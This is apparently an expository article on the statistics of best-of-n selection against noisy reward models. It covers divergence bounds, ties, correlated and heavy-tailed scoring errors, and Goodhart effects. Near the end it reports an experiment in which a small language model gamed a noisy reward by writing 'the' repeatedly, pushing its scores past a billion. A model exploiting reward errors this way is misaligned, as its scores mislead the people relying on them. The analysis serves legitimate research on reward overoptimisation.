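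The mutual information between the winner's index and the errors is also smaller than log n here, at 0.75 nats compared with log 10 = 2.30. About five of the ten samples are copies of the overrated output, and chance decides which copy wins, so knowing all the errors wouldn't identify the winning index. Beirami and colleagues' true divergence of 0.685 accounts for most of the mutual information. Russo and Zou's bound is 1.22σ with the actual mutual information, compared with 2.15σ with log n.

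### When the formula is accurate

Long answers seldom repeat word for word, and for them the formula is usually close. If no output has a base probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that

gap ≤ 2n(n−1) · Σ p(y)² ≤ 2n(n−1)δ

where p(y) is the base probability of output y. They conclude that the formula is accurate when n²δ is small. The sum Σ p(y)² is the chance that two independent samples are identical, and n samples contain n(n−1)/2 pairs. The first bound is therefore four times the expected number of identical pairs in the batch.

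Suppose a model writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. If no answer is more likely than that, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 0.013 nats at n = 16. Most long answers are far less likely than this one.

The formula can be accurate even when n²δ is large. With L equally likely outputs and n well below L, the gap is about (n/L)²/24. For L = 10,000 and n = 1,000, that is 0.0004 nats, while the bound above allows a gap of nearly 200. Even at n = L the formula is only 0.04 nats too high, as the table shows for ten outputs. Beirami and colleagues plotted the divergence for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely outputs and saw it level off around n = L in each case, which fits the ceiling of log L.

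Unequal probabilities produce less regular curves. In another of their examples, the best of five outputs has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100 the best output rarely appears, so the second best usually wins. The divergence is then 1.41 nats, close to log 4, while the formula gives 3.62. The divergence climbs again once n is large enough for the best output to appear, eventually approaching log 10,000, or 9.21 nats.

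Real language models can also have few likely answers. Beirami and colleagues ran four prompts through Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. For prompts that leave the model little choice of wording, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already clearly too high at about 20 samples. The other prompts included a request for three tips on staying healthy, which allows many more answers. The researchers picked the prompts by hand, so the results don't show how often the problem arises.

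The first version of the experiment used the model's own log-probability for the answer as the reward. This is an especially hard test for the formula because the top-scoring output is also the most likely one, which makes p as large as possible and the ceiling log(1/p) as low as possible. A second version rewarded short answers and showed similar trends. With a reward model that gives higher scores to unusual answers, p could be much smaller for the same prompt.

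### Estimating the true divergence

Calculating the divergence exactly requires the probability and rank of every possible output, which is impractical for a language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the base probability ε of the winning output:

d(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) · log[(1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε]

The second term treats the winner as the best possible output and counts its whole interval of ranks as one outcome. The first term applies the continuous formula to all ranks below that interval. If ε really is the base probability of the best output, d(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence. With two equally likely outputs and n = 10, d(ε) is 0.687 nats and the true divergence is 0.685 nats.

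In practice nobody knows whether the best possible output was among the samples. Beirami and colleagues therefore estimate the divergence from the probability of the winning output and average the estimate over repeated runs. They conjecture that this average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but they found no counterexample in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. They prove that each estimate lies between zero and the KL formula, so the average never exceeds the formula. If the conjecture is false, the average could sometimes be lower than the true divergence.

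A single estimate can still be far off. In the example with five outputs and n = 100, the rare best output appears in about 1% of runs, and the estimate is then 3.62 nats. In almost all other runs it is 1.39. The average is 1.41, which matches the true value to two decimals, but a person who made only a few runs would probably never see the higher figure. This can happen whenever a rare output has a very high score.

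Beirami and colleagues also extend the upper bound to blockwise best-of-n, which generates n short continuations, keeps the best one, and repeats from there until the answer is complete. The divergence is at most the KL formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks. With 4 candidates per block and 10 blocks, the bound is 6.4 nats. For whole answers, the formula reaches that value only at nearly 1,600 samples. Choosing block by block can therefore apply much more selection than choosing among whole answers with the same n.

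### Tied scores

Ties can make the formula inaccurate even if the model never repeats itself. Suppose a program checker returns only pass or fail, one program in ten passes, and the system breaks ties at random. With 64 samples, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.88%. Random tie-breaking doesn't change the relative probabilities of different passing programs, so the divergence depends only on the shift from 10% passing to 99.88%:

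D = 0.9988 · log(0.9988/0.1) + 0.0012 · log(0.0012/0.9) ≈ 2.29 nats

The formula gives 3.17 nats, and both figures would stay the same even if the model had billions of equally unlikely outputs. A small n²δ doesn't make the formula accurate here, because that result assumes different outputs get different scores. With random tie-breaking, the relevant δ is the probability of the most likely score, which is 0.9 for a fail. For the same reason, a grader that gives whole marks from 1 to 10, each equally often, produces the divergences in the ten-output column of the table above.

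The way the system breaks ties affects the divergence. If it picks the shortest passing program, it ranks by two criteria, and different programs seldom tie on both. If length and any further tie-breaker separate all the programs, and each program is unlikely, the divergence returns to about 3.17 nats. The pass rate stays at 99.88%, so the additional 0.88 nats come entirely from the preference for short programs.

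With a pass/fail check, a developer would more naturally keep sampling until a program passes. Beirami and colleagues call this *rewind-and-repeat*. Its divergence is exactly log(1/w), where w is the probability that a sample passes. Here w is 1/10, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats, and the procedure needs ten samples on average. Best-of-64 uses 64 samples and moves the distribution almost as far. If the first passing sample is the Mth, then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), or zero when M is 1, is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, so the developer can estimate it without knowing w.

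Ties also reduce how often the winner beats a new sample from the base policy. If no two of n + 1 samples tie, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first n beats the last one with probability n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound when ties count as half a win. For n = 64 the bound is 98.5%. With the pass/fail check, the win rate is only 94.9%, because one new sample in ten also passes and ties with the winner.

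To see how ties affect the bounds on overstatement, suppose that all the programs are equally bad and the checker passes 10% of them by mistake. The checker's mistakes are fixed, and a pass scores 1 and a fail 0. After subtracting the average score, the error is +0.9 for a pass and −0.1 for a fail. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.43, although the standard deviation is only 0.3. At n = 64 the overstatement is just under 0.90. The true divergence, which accounts for ties, gives a bound of 0.91, compared with 1.08 from the KL formula and 1.23 from log n. Accounting for ties therefore removes nearly all of the KL formula's excess over the actual overstatement. Even so, all three bounds exceed 0.9, the largest error possible on the checker's scale, so none of them improves on that limit.

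### Fresh errors

The true divergence of the outputs gives a valid and often tighter bound than the KL formula when errors are fixed, but it can give a false bound when errors are fresh. If all candidates are equally good and a grader adds a new Gaussian error each time it scores one, selection leaves the output distribution unchanged, as in the earlier example of one sentence produced four times. The output divergence is then zero, so the transport inequality would give a bound of zero, but the overstatement at n = 16 is 1.77σ, the same as with a fixed error.

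The transport inequality still holds. It limits how much the average of a quantity can change when a distribution changes, provided the quantity depends only on what the distribution describes. The output distribution is enough for a fixed error, which depends only on the output. A fresh error also depends on chance at the time of scoring, so the inequality has to be applied to the joint distribution of the output and its error.

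Under the base policy, one draws an output and then scores it. Under best-of-n, one keeps the output that scored highest, along with the error it received. The chain rule splits the divergence between these two joint distributions:

D(output and error) = D(output) + average D(error, given the output)

If the error is fixed, the output determines it, and the last term is zero. If the errors are fresh and the candidates equally good, the first term is zero and the whole divergence is in the last one. The transport inequality applied to the joint distribution gives

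overstatement ≤ σ√(2·D(output and error))

where the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the base policy.

If the fresh errors are continuous, even two copies of the same sentence get different scores, so there are no ties. The derivation for untied scores then applies to the pair of output and error, and the joint divergence is exactly log n − (n−1)/n, even when this formula is only an upper bound for the output alone. At n = 16 the joint divergence is 1.84 nats, and the bound is 1.92σ, as for fixed Gaussian errors.

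When quality and fresh error both vary, selection changes the output distribution, but by less than the formula gives. Suppose quality and error are independent Gaussians, each with standard deviation σ. On average, half of the winner's lead over the mean score then comes from quality, so the best of 16 has quality 1.25σ above the mean. The other half comes from error, so the score overstates the winner's quality by 1.25σ too. Treating the winner's quality as approximately Gaussian gives an output divergence of roughly 0.8 nats, compared with 1.84 for output and error together. Using the output divergence to bound the overstatement would give about 1.28σ, which is valid here only because quality and error are interchangeable.

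If quality varies only half as much as the error, the overstatement rises to 1.58σ while the output divergence falls to about 0.32 nats. Using that divergence in the transport inequality would give 0.80σ, about half the actual overstatement. The less the candidates differ in quality, the safer a noisy grader looks to someone who checks only the output divergence.

The effect of duplicate answers depends on whether the system gives each copy a fresh score or reuses a stored one. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and an equally good one 10% of the time. If the grader scores all 16 samples separately, the common answer gets many chances at a high score, and the output distribution doesn't change. If the system scores each distinct answer once and reuses the score for its copies, both answers appear in about 81% of batches, and each wins half of those. The rarer answer's share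 rises from 10% to 41%, a divergence of 0.32 nats. But the winner's score now contains the larger of at most two errors, so the average overstatement falls from 1.77σ to 0.46σ.

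## Candidates that differ in real quality

When candidates are equally good, the winner's lead in score over an average sample is all error. Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score is also evidence of quality, and part of the winner's lead reflects a real difference. If quality and error are both Gaussian, that part has a simple formula.

### How the winner's score divides

Measure quality from the average sample, so that the true quality R of a random sample has mean zero, and let its standard deviation be τ. Let the scoring error ε have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let quality and error be Gaussian and independent. The score S = R + ε then has variance τ² + σ², and the winner's score averages

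E[winner's score] = √(τ² + σ²) · mₙ

where mₙ is the expected largest of n standard Gaussians (1.77 for n = 16).

To find how much of this is quality, write R as a multiple of the score plus a remainder:

R = wS + (R − wS), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The covariance of R and S is τ², so this choice of w makes the remainder uncorrelated with the score. For jointly Gaussian quantities, uncorrelated means independent. The remainder therefore has no influence on which sample wins, and it averages zero for the winner as it does for every other sample. The winner's expected quality is w times its expected score, and the rest is error:

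quality = τ²/√(τ² + σ²) · mₙ

overstatement = σ²/√(τ² + σ²) · mₙ

The following table gives the results for n = 16 and σ = 1. The last column is the quality that a scorer without errors would find.

| τ | Winner's quality | Overstatement | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.79 | 3.53 |

The overstatement falls as τ rises, although the scorer is no more accurate in the last row than in the first. When candidates differ more in quality, fewer of them are close enough for scoring errors to change which one is selected.

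The log n bound and the KL bound contain no term for quality, so at τ = σ = 1 they remain at 2.35 and 1.92, while the actual overstatement is 1.25. Applying the transport inequality to the whole score, whose standard deviation is √(τ² + σ²), and then taking only the error's share of the result gives a tighter bound of 1.35. This is 8% too high, the same margin as for equally good candidates. But this version requires quality and error to be Gaussian, while the original bounds require only sub-Gaussian errors.

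### Overstatement without harm

At τ = σ = 1, raising n from 16 to 1,000 raises both the overstatement and the winner's true quality from 1.25 to 2.29. The scorer's errors do lower the winner's quality, since a perfect scorer would have reached 1.77 with 16 samples, but the user still benefits from every increase in n.

In this model, the winner's score overstates its quality at every n above 1, but a larger n never harms the user by producing a worse output than a smaller n would have. The overstatement becomes a practical problem when someone relies on the score itself. For example, a developer who releases an answer only if it scores at least 2 should know that answers scoring exactly 2 have an average quality of 1.

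Gao and colleagues derive the same division and call it *regressional Goodhart*, after one of the four categories in David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of Goodhart's law. In their account, the gain in score from selection divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. They note that if this were the only effect, true quality would always rise with the score. Since true quality eventually fell in their experiments, they conclude that either the noise violates the assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is at work.

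Dropping the assumption of independence does not rescue the Gaussian model as an explanation for such declines. If quality and error are jointly Gaussian but correlated, the winner's expected quality is

Cov(R, S)/√Var(S) · mₙ

The covariance doesn't depend on n, so in any jointly Gaussian model quality either rises with n throughout or falls from the second sample on. It can't rise and then fall. Quality falls only if better outputs get lower scores on average, and a scorer that bad would be easy to notice.

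In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) prove that if the candidates' errors are independent and Gaussian with the same σ, the expected quality at a given score never decreases as the score rises, even when quality is not Gaussian. Picking the highest score is then the best available choice, and a larger n cannot lower the expected quality of the selected candidate. This can fail when the errors are not Gaussian. In their counterexample, quality is +1 or −1 and the error is +10 or −10, each with equal probability. A candidate that scores 9 must have quality −1 and error +10, while one that scores −9 must have quality +1 and error −10, so the lower-scoring candidate is better.

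### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have found the same problem in choosing between projects. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that someone who estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. They call the overstatement "expected disappointment."

On average, the winner's estimate is never below its true value, whatever the distribution of the errors, as long as each estimate is right on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about their article, includes a short proof. One version compares the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, which on average equals the best option's true value. That value is at least as high as the winner's true value.

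Smith and Winkler's basic example has three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of one. They space the true values a distance Δ apart. The disappointment shrinks as Δ grows, but the original article had it shrinking far too fast because of a mistake in the simulation. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) gives the right values:

| Δ | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected | Chance of picking the best |
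|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |

At Δ = 1 the procedure picks the best option nearly three times in four, but the winner's estimate is still half a standard deviation too high on average. Even when the best option wins, its estimate tends to be too high, because it is more likely to win when its error is positive.

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards a prior mean, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the Gaussian model, this means multiplying the score by w. At τ = σ = 1, a winning score of 2.5 becomes an estimated quality of 1.25, and the overstatement disappears. The factor doesn't depend on n, because once the winner's score is known, the other candidates' scores give no further information about its quality.

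The weight w depends on τ and σ, which a developer has to estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's analysis as hierarchical Bayesian, meaning it treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and can learn its spread from the data. But for best-of-n, the variance of the scores gives only the sum τ² + σ². If the errors are fresh each time an answer is scored, scoring each answer twice lets the developer estimate σ² and subtract it from the sum to get τ². If the errors are fixed, rescoring cannot separate the two, and someone has to judge a sample of outputs independently.

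When each scoring has a fresh error, one can also choose the winner by one set of scores and estimate its quality by another. With 16 candidates, each scored twice, choosing by the first score and reporting the second gives a winner of quality 1.25 with no overstatement. Choosing by the average of both scores gives a better winner, at 1.44, but its average score is 0.72 too high. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared methods of this kind on simulated experiments with several treatments and found that none was always best. Taking the winner's result at face value worked best when the treatments differed a lot. Cross-fitting, which separates the data used for choosing from the data used for estimating, worked best when they were similar.

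### One real signal among 1,000 candidates

Russo and Zou use a simulation to show how differences in quality affect the information in a choice. Of their 1,000 candidates, 999 have a true value of zero and one has a true value of μ, which they vary from 1 to 4. Every measurement has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, and an analyst reports the candidate with the highest measurement. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the entropy of the choice and the bias both fall as μ rises.

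Numerical integration of the same model gives the values below. The bound is √(2I), where I is the mutual information. This equals the entropy of the choice because the true values are fixed and only the errors vary.

| μ | Real signal wins | Entropy (nats) | Overstatement | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 6.88 | 3.23 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 12% | 6.44 | 3.06 | 3.59 |
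| 3 | 41% | 4.74 | 2.32 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 76% | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.09 |

A real advantage μ of 1 or 2 hardly helps a candidate. The largest of 999 errors is usually above 3, so a candidate with an advantage of 1 still needs an error of more than 2 to win. Once μ passes 3, the better candidate often wins without much luck, so the choice becomes predictable and its entropy falls sharply.

The bound falls more slowly than the overstatement, and at μ = 4 it is almost twice as high. Most of the gap comes from the last step of Russo and Zou's proof, which replaces the winners' average error with the root of their average squared error. Equally good candidates all have the same average error when they win, so the step doesn't loosen the bound for them. Here the real signal's measurement is about 0.4 too high on average when it wins, while a worthless candidate's is 3.4 too high. These errors are so unequal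 that their average is well below their root mean square.

In best-of-n, the entropy of the winner's index is always log n before the qualities are known. When the candidates differ in quality, knowing the qualities lowers this entropy. If the errors are independent of quality, the mutual information between the index and the errors is at most the remaining entropy, which can therefore replace log n in the bound.

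### Two ways to spend 64 gradings

If the errors are fresh, a developer who can afford 64 gradings may use them on 64 different candidates or grade fewer candidates several times and average the results. Averaging k gradings divides σ² by k. For τ = σ = 1 the formulas give:

| Candidates | Gradings each | Winner's quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
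| 16 | 4 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.34 | 0.17 |

Going from 64 candidates graded once to 16 graded four times lowers quality by 5%, removes three quarters of the overstatement, and requires generating 48 fewer answers. Going only as far as 32 candidates improves quality a little. Repeated grading helps more when the grader is worse. If σ is 2 instead of 1, 64 candidates graded once give a quality of 1.05 and an overstatement of 4.19, while 16 graded four times give 1.25 for both.

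Repeated grading reduces the overstatement more when candidates differ in quality than when they are equally good. With 16 candidates of differing quality, grading each one four times instead of once reduces the overstatement from 1.25 to 0.39, whereas it would only halve if they were equally good. The reduction is larger because, when errors are smaller, quality also affects more strongly which candidate wins.

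Repeated grading doesn't help when the errors are fixed, because each repeat has the same error. If a frozen reward model grades 16 candidates four times each, the winner is the same as if it had graded them once. The winner's quality is 1.25, the reward overstates it by 1.25, and three quarters of the gradings are wasted. Using all 64 gradings on different candidates raises the winner's quality to 1.66.

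Many graders make both kinds of error. If half of the error variance is fixed and half is fresh, choosing among 16 candidates graded four times each gives a quality of 1.39 and an overstatement of 0.87. Unlimited regrading would still leave an overstatement of 0.72. Averaging several different reward models could reduce a fixed error, but only the part the models don't share. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings.

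### Errors that all candidates share

Errors may also be correlated across the candidates for one prompt. Suppose any two candidates' errors have correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. Each error is then the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part doesn't change the ranking, so the only part of the error that affects selection is the individual part, whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ).

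For equally good candidates, the overstatement is therefore σ√(1 − ρ) · mₙ. At ρ = 0.75, this is half the value for independent errors. When quality also varies, the formulas for the winner use (1 − ρ)σ² in place of σ². At τ = σ = 1 and n = 16, a correlation of 0.75 gives a quality of 1.58 and an overstatement of 0.39, the same as with four fresh gradings.

The shared part averages zero over many prompts, but for any single prompt it stays in the winner's score. In this example it has a standard deviation of 0.87, more than twice the overstatement. It doesn't affect the choice among answers to one prompt, but it makes scores from different prompts hard to compare. Gao and colleagues deal with a similar problem between models by shifting each model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero.

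Quality can also have a part shared by all answers to a prompt, since almost every sample answers an easy prompt well. This part cancels in the same way, so the relevant τ is the spread in quality among answers to the same prompt. A scorer can therefore look accurate on a test that mixes easy and hard prompts and still be poor at distinguishing between 16 answers to one prompt.

### Errors of unequal size

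The results so far assume that σ is the same for every candidate. When σ varies, the highest score tends to belong to a candidate that the scorer judges less accurately. Suppose τ = 1, and the scorer has σ = 0.5 for eight of 16 candidates and σ = 2 for the other eight. This could happen if a reward model had seen many short answers in training and few long ones. In this example, the highest score belongs to one of the noisy eight 86% of the time. The winner's quality averages 0.84, and its score is too high by an average of 2.44.

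Ignoring the noisy candidates would raise the average quality to 1.27, even though it throws away half the samples. The best policy multiplies each score by τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²), where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error for candidate i, and picks the highest result, which gives an average of 1.31. Under this policy, an accurately judged candidate with a score of 1 (shrunk to 0.8) beats a noisy one with a score of 3 (shrunk to 0.6). If every candidate had the same σᵢ, shrinking the scores would change the estimate of the winner's quality but not which candidate wins.

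Russo and Zou's version of their bound for this case replaces σ² with the average of σᵢ² over the winners, which is larger than the average over all candidates because noisier candidates win more often. Here it allows an overstatement of up to 4.4.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that picking the highest score can be arbitrarily bad. In their construction, about 6 log n of the n candidates, or 41 of 1,000, have enormous errors in their scores, and the rest have none. One of the candidates with a large positive error almost certainly wins, and since its score contains almost no information about its quality, the result is not much better than a random pick. Suppose quality is 1,000 with a probability of one in 1,000 and zero otherwise. The best of 1,000 candidates then averages 632, while the one with the highest score averages at most 4.

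Bax and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty of c·σᵢ from each score when choosing online advertisements by their estimated click rates. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show that this can also fail badly, because a penalty small enough to keep moderately noisy candidates in contention may be too small to exclude the very noisy ones. They recommend choosing a fraction at random, discarding that fraction of the candidates, starting with the noisiest, and picking the highest score among the rest. This requires only a ranking of the candidates by noise. If half the candidates have small errors, the method guarantees only one eightieth of the expected quality of the best candidate, though typical results may be much better.

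A developer using best-of-n rarely knows even that ranking, and unequal errors can then make the winner's true quality fall as n grows. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer is exact for 99% of a model's outputs but has Gaussian errors with σ = 10 for the rest. With 64 samples, the winner's quality averages about 1.8, since most winners are scored exactly. With 1,000 samples, about ten have noisy scores. One of these almost always wins, and the winner's average quality drops to about 0.2.

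## Scoring errors with heavier tails than the Gaussian

A scorer that is exact for 99% of outputs and badly wrong for the rest makes extreme errors far more often than a scorer with Gaussian errors of the same standard deviation. Suppose again that all candidates are equally good and a frozen reward model scores them, with n fixed at 100 and only the error distribution changing. As long as the errors are continuous, the choice carries log 100 = 4.61 nats and the KL formula gives 3.62 nats, because both depend only on ranks. The overstatement also depends on the sizes of the errors. Measured from the average error, it is 2.5 for a standard Gaussian, 4.2 for an exponential distribution with mean 1, and about 16 for a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 2. An error from this Pareto distribution exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1, so its mean is 2 and its variance is infinite.

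### The largest of n errors

At n = 100, 63% of winners come from the top 1% of errors, whatever the distribution. The top 1% starts 2.3 above the mean for the Gaussian, 3.6 for the exponential and 8 for the Pareto.

The largest of n errors usually lies near the value that a single error exceeds with probability 1/n. For Gaussian errors this is about √(2 log n), as before. The other two distributions grow faster:

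exponential: e^(−x) = 1/n, so x = log n

Pareto: x^(−2) = 1/n, so x = √n

For exponential errors with mean 1, the exact average of the largest can be found by treating the errors as the ringing times of n independent alarm clocks. The first clock rings after 1/n on average. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the next takes another 1/(n−1) on average, and so on until the last rings at an average time of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Subtracting the mean of 1 leaves roughly log n − 0.42.

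A Pareto error can be written as 1/√v, where v is uniform between 0 and 1, and the largest error belongs to the smallest v:

E[max] = ∫₀¹ n(1−v)^(n−1) · v^(−1/2) dv ≈ √(πn)

The following table gives the overstatement. The Gaussian and exponential errors both have a standard deviation of 1, while the Pareto errors have no finite standard deviation.

| n | Gaussian | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
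| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.38 | 5.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 54.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 175 |

With two candidates, exponential errors cause slightly less overstatement than Gaussian errors, because most exponential errors are small. The long tail matters only when n is large enough that the candidates are likely to include an error from it. Reducing n helps more when tails are heavy. Going from 100 candidates to 50 lowers the overstatement by 10% for Gaussian errors, 16% for exponential errors and 33% for Pareto errors.

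The Pareto average is also hard to measure. In half of all batches of 100, the largest error is less than about 10 above the mean, but in 1% of batches it is nearly 100 or more above the mean. An estimate of the overstatement from a few dozen batches would therefore probably be too low.

### The sub-gamma bound

The exponential distribution isn't sub-Gaussian for any σ, because its moment generating function is infinite from λ = 1 upwards. Below 1 it is finite, and that is enough for a weaker bound. Mroueh calls a mean-zero error *sub-gamma* on the right, with variance factor σ² and scale c, if

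log E[e^(λε)] ≤ λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c.

For an exponential error minus its mean, the left side is −λ − log(1−λ), and the condition holds with σ = 1 and c = 1.

The bound follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, as in the Gaussian case. If D is the KL divergence of the winner's error distribution from the ordinary one, then

overstatement ≤ D/λ + λσ²/(2(1 − cλ))

for every permitted λ. The best choice is λ = √(2D)/(σ + c√(2D)), which gives

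overstatement ≤ σ√(2D) + cD

At small divergences the square root term dominates, and the bound is close to the Gaussian one. At large divergences the linear term dominates, and because D grows like log n, the bound grows at the same rate as the exponential maximum. The next table checks the bound on exponential errors, with D from the KL formula. The last column gives the Gaussian bound for the same standard deviation.

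| n | Exact overstatement | Sub-gamma bound | Gaussian bound (not valid here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.38 | 3.75 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 4.19 | 6.30 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 6.49 | 9.35 | 3.44 |

The Gaussian bound is already false at n = 5, and even the looser bound σ√(2 log n) fails from n = 16 onward. A developer who measured the standard deviation correctly but assumed Gaussian tails would therefore get a wrong guarantee at ordinary values of n.

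The sub-gamma bound holds but is 50% above the true value at n = 100. Using the exponential's exact moment generating function would lower the bound from 6.30 to 5.48. No bound that depends only on D can be lower, because one policy with the same D reaches 5.48. That policy's errors are exponential, with a mean and standard deviation of about 6.5, whereas the largest of 100 errors has a standard deviation of only 1.3.

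Mroueh concludes from the linear term that the ceiling on reward improvement is higher if rewards have sub-gamma tails under the base policy, so a developer might look for a base policy with such tails. That makes sense if the long tail consists of unusually good outputs, but if it consists of scoring errors, the higher ceiling only allows larger overestimates of quality.

### When the moment generating function is infinite

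Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. The Pareto, lognormal and Student's t distributions are heavy-tailed, but the exponential isn't. If the error ε is heavy-tailed, E[e^(λε)] is infinite for every positive λ.

This breaks the third step of Russo and Zou's proof. The steps that express the mutual information as a divergence and discard the losers' errors still hold. But the Donsker–Varadhan inequality then reads

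D ≥ λ · overstatement − ∞

which is true and useless, and no choice of λ helps.

A better proof could not fix this, because Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. With the Pareto errors above, one error in 100 million exceeds 10,000. Suppose a policy raises this to one in 1,000 and leaves the relative probabilities of errors on each side of 10,000 unchanged. Errors above 10,000 average 20,000, so the average error rises by 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.0105 nats. Best-of-100 raises the average error by less, 15.7, despite a much larger divergence of 3.62 nats. With exponential errors, the sub-gamma bound limits the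 increase at 0.0105 nats to 0.16.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" refers to policies that gain enormous scores this way while their true quality stays at the base policy's level. Reinforcement learning can find such policies. Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward to which they had added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appears. They used a KL penalty, adjusted during training, to try to keep the model close to its starting point, but the model still learned to write "the" over and over, and its scores passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the settings, and that capping the rewards would have prevented this failure.

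Best-of-n cannot produce the policy in the Pareto example with 100 samples. It multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, and that policy multiplies some probabilities by 100,000. KL divergence hardly registers the difference, because it averages the logarithm of the factor over the new policy, and the affected outputs are rare even there. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, therefore use the *Rényi divergence*, which depends on a power of the factor:

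D_α(q ‖ p) = (1/(α−1)) · log E[(q(y)/p(y))^α], with y drawn from p and α > 1

The Rényi divergence of order α for best-of-n is at most log(n^α/(α(n−1)+1))/(α−1), which never exceeds log n. At α = 2, it is 3.92 nats for best-of-100 and 4.62 nats for the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats.

### Weibull errors

A Weibull error exceeds x with probability exp(−x^θ). At θ = 1 its distribution is exponential, and for θ below 1 it is heavy-tailed, with a tail between those of the exponential and the Pareto. A Weibull error is an exponential error raised to the power 1/θ, so the largest of n grows like (log n)^(1/θ). For θ = 1/2, the overstatement at n = 100 is 26.5. This is larger than for the Pareto errors in absolute terms, but it is 5.9 standard deviations because these errors have a standard deviation of 4.5.

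Zhang and colleagues use Weibull errors to show that mutual information can also stay small while the overstatement grows. Their selection rule picks the highest score with a small probability, of order 1/log n, and otherwise picks a candidate at random. If that probability is 1/log n and θ = 1/2, the mutual information between the choice and the errors is 0.59 nats at n = 1,000 and 0.74 nats at a million, and its limit is one nat. The overstatement is 1.8 standard deviations at n = 1,000 and 3.3 at a million, and it keeps growing. Russo and Zou's formula would give 1.1 and 1.2 standard deviations for the same two values of n. Under pure best-of-n, the mutual information is log n, so it grows too, but the formula still underestimates the overstatement.

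An error is *sub-Weibull* if its tails are at least as light as a Weibull's:

P(|ε| ≥ x) ≤ 2·exp(−(x/K)^θ)

for some K. The case θ = 2 corresponds to sub-Gaussian errors. For θ below 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected largest of n such errors is at most

K′ · [log(n + e^((1−θ)/θ))]^(1/θ)

where K′ is the smallest number with E[exp((|ε|/K′)^θ)] ≤ 2. The errors needn't be independent. In the example with θ = 1/2 and n = 100, the bound is 86, and the expected largest error, before subtracting the mean of 2, is 28.5. The growth rate cannot be improved, since Weibull errors attain it.

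They also use the Rényi divergence of best-of-n to bound the reward it gains, again at order (log n)^(1/θ). The constants in that theorem are large, and for the same example the bound is roughly 2,700, about 100 times the true value, so it is informative only about the growth rate. They conclude from this rate that best-of-n does not suffer severe catastrophic Goodhart when rewards are sub-Weibull.

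### What happens to quality

The candidates now differ in quality. Kwa and colleagues study how the quality of samples scoring at least t changes as t rises. Their results carry over to best-of-n because, given the second-highest score, the winner is distributed like an ordinary sample that scores above it. The second-highest score therefore acts as the threshold t, and it rises as n grows.

Suppose quality and error are independent. A sample of quality v reaches a score of t only if its error is at least t − v, so one extra point of quality lowers the required error by one point. How much this raises the chance of reaching t depends on the tail of the error distribution. An error of at least 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as an error of at least 10 with standard Gaussian errors, 2.7 times as likely with exponential errors, and only 1.2 times as likely with the Pareto errors. As t increases,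 the Gaussian ratio grows without limit and the Pareto ratio approaches 1.

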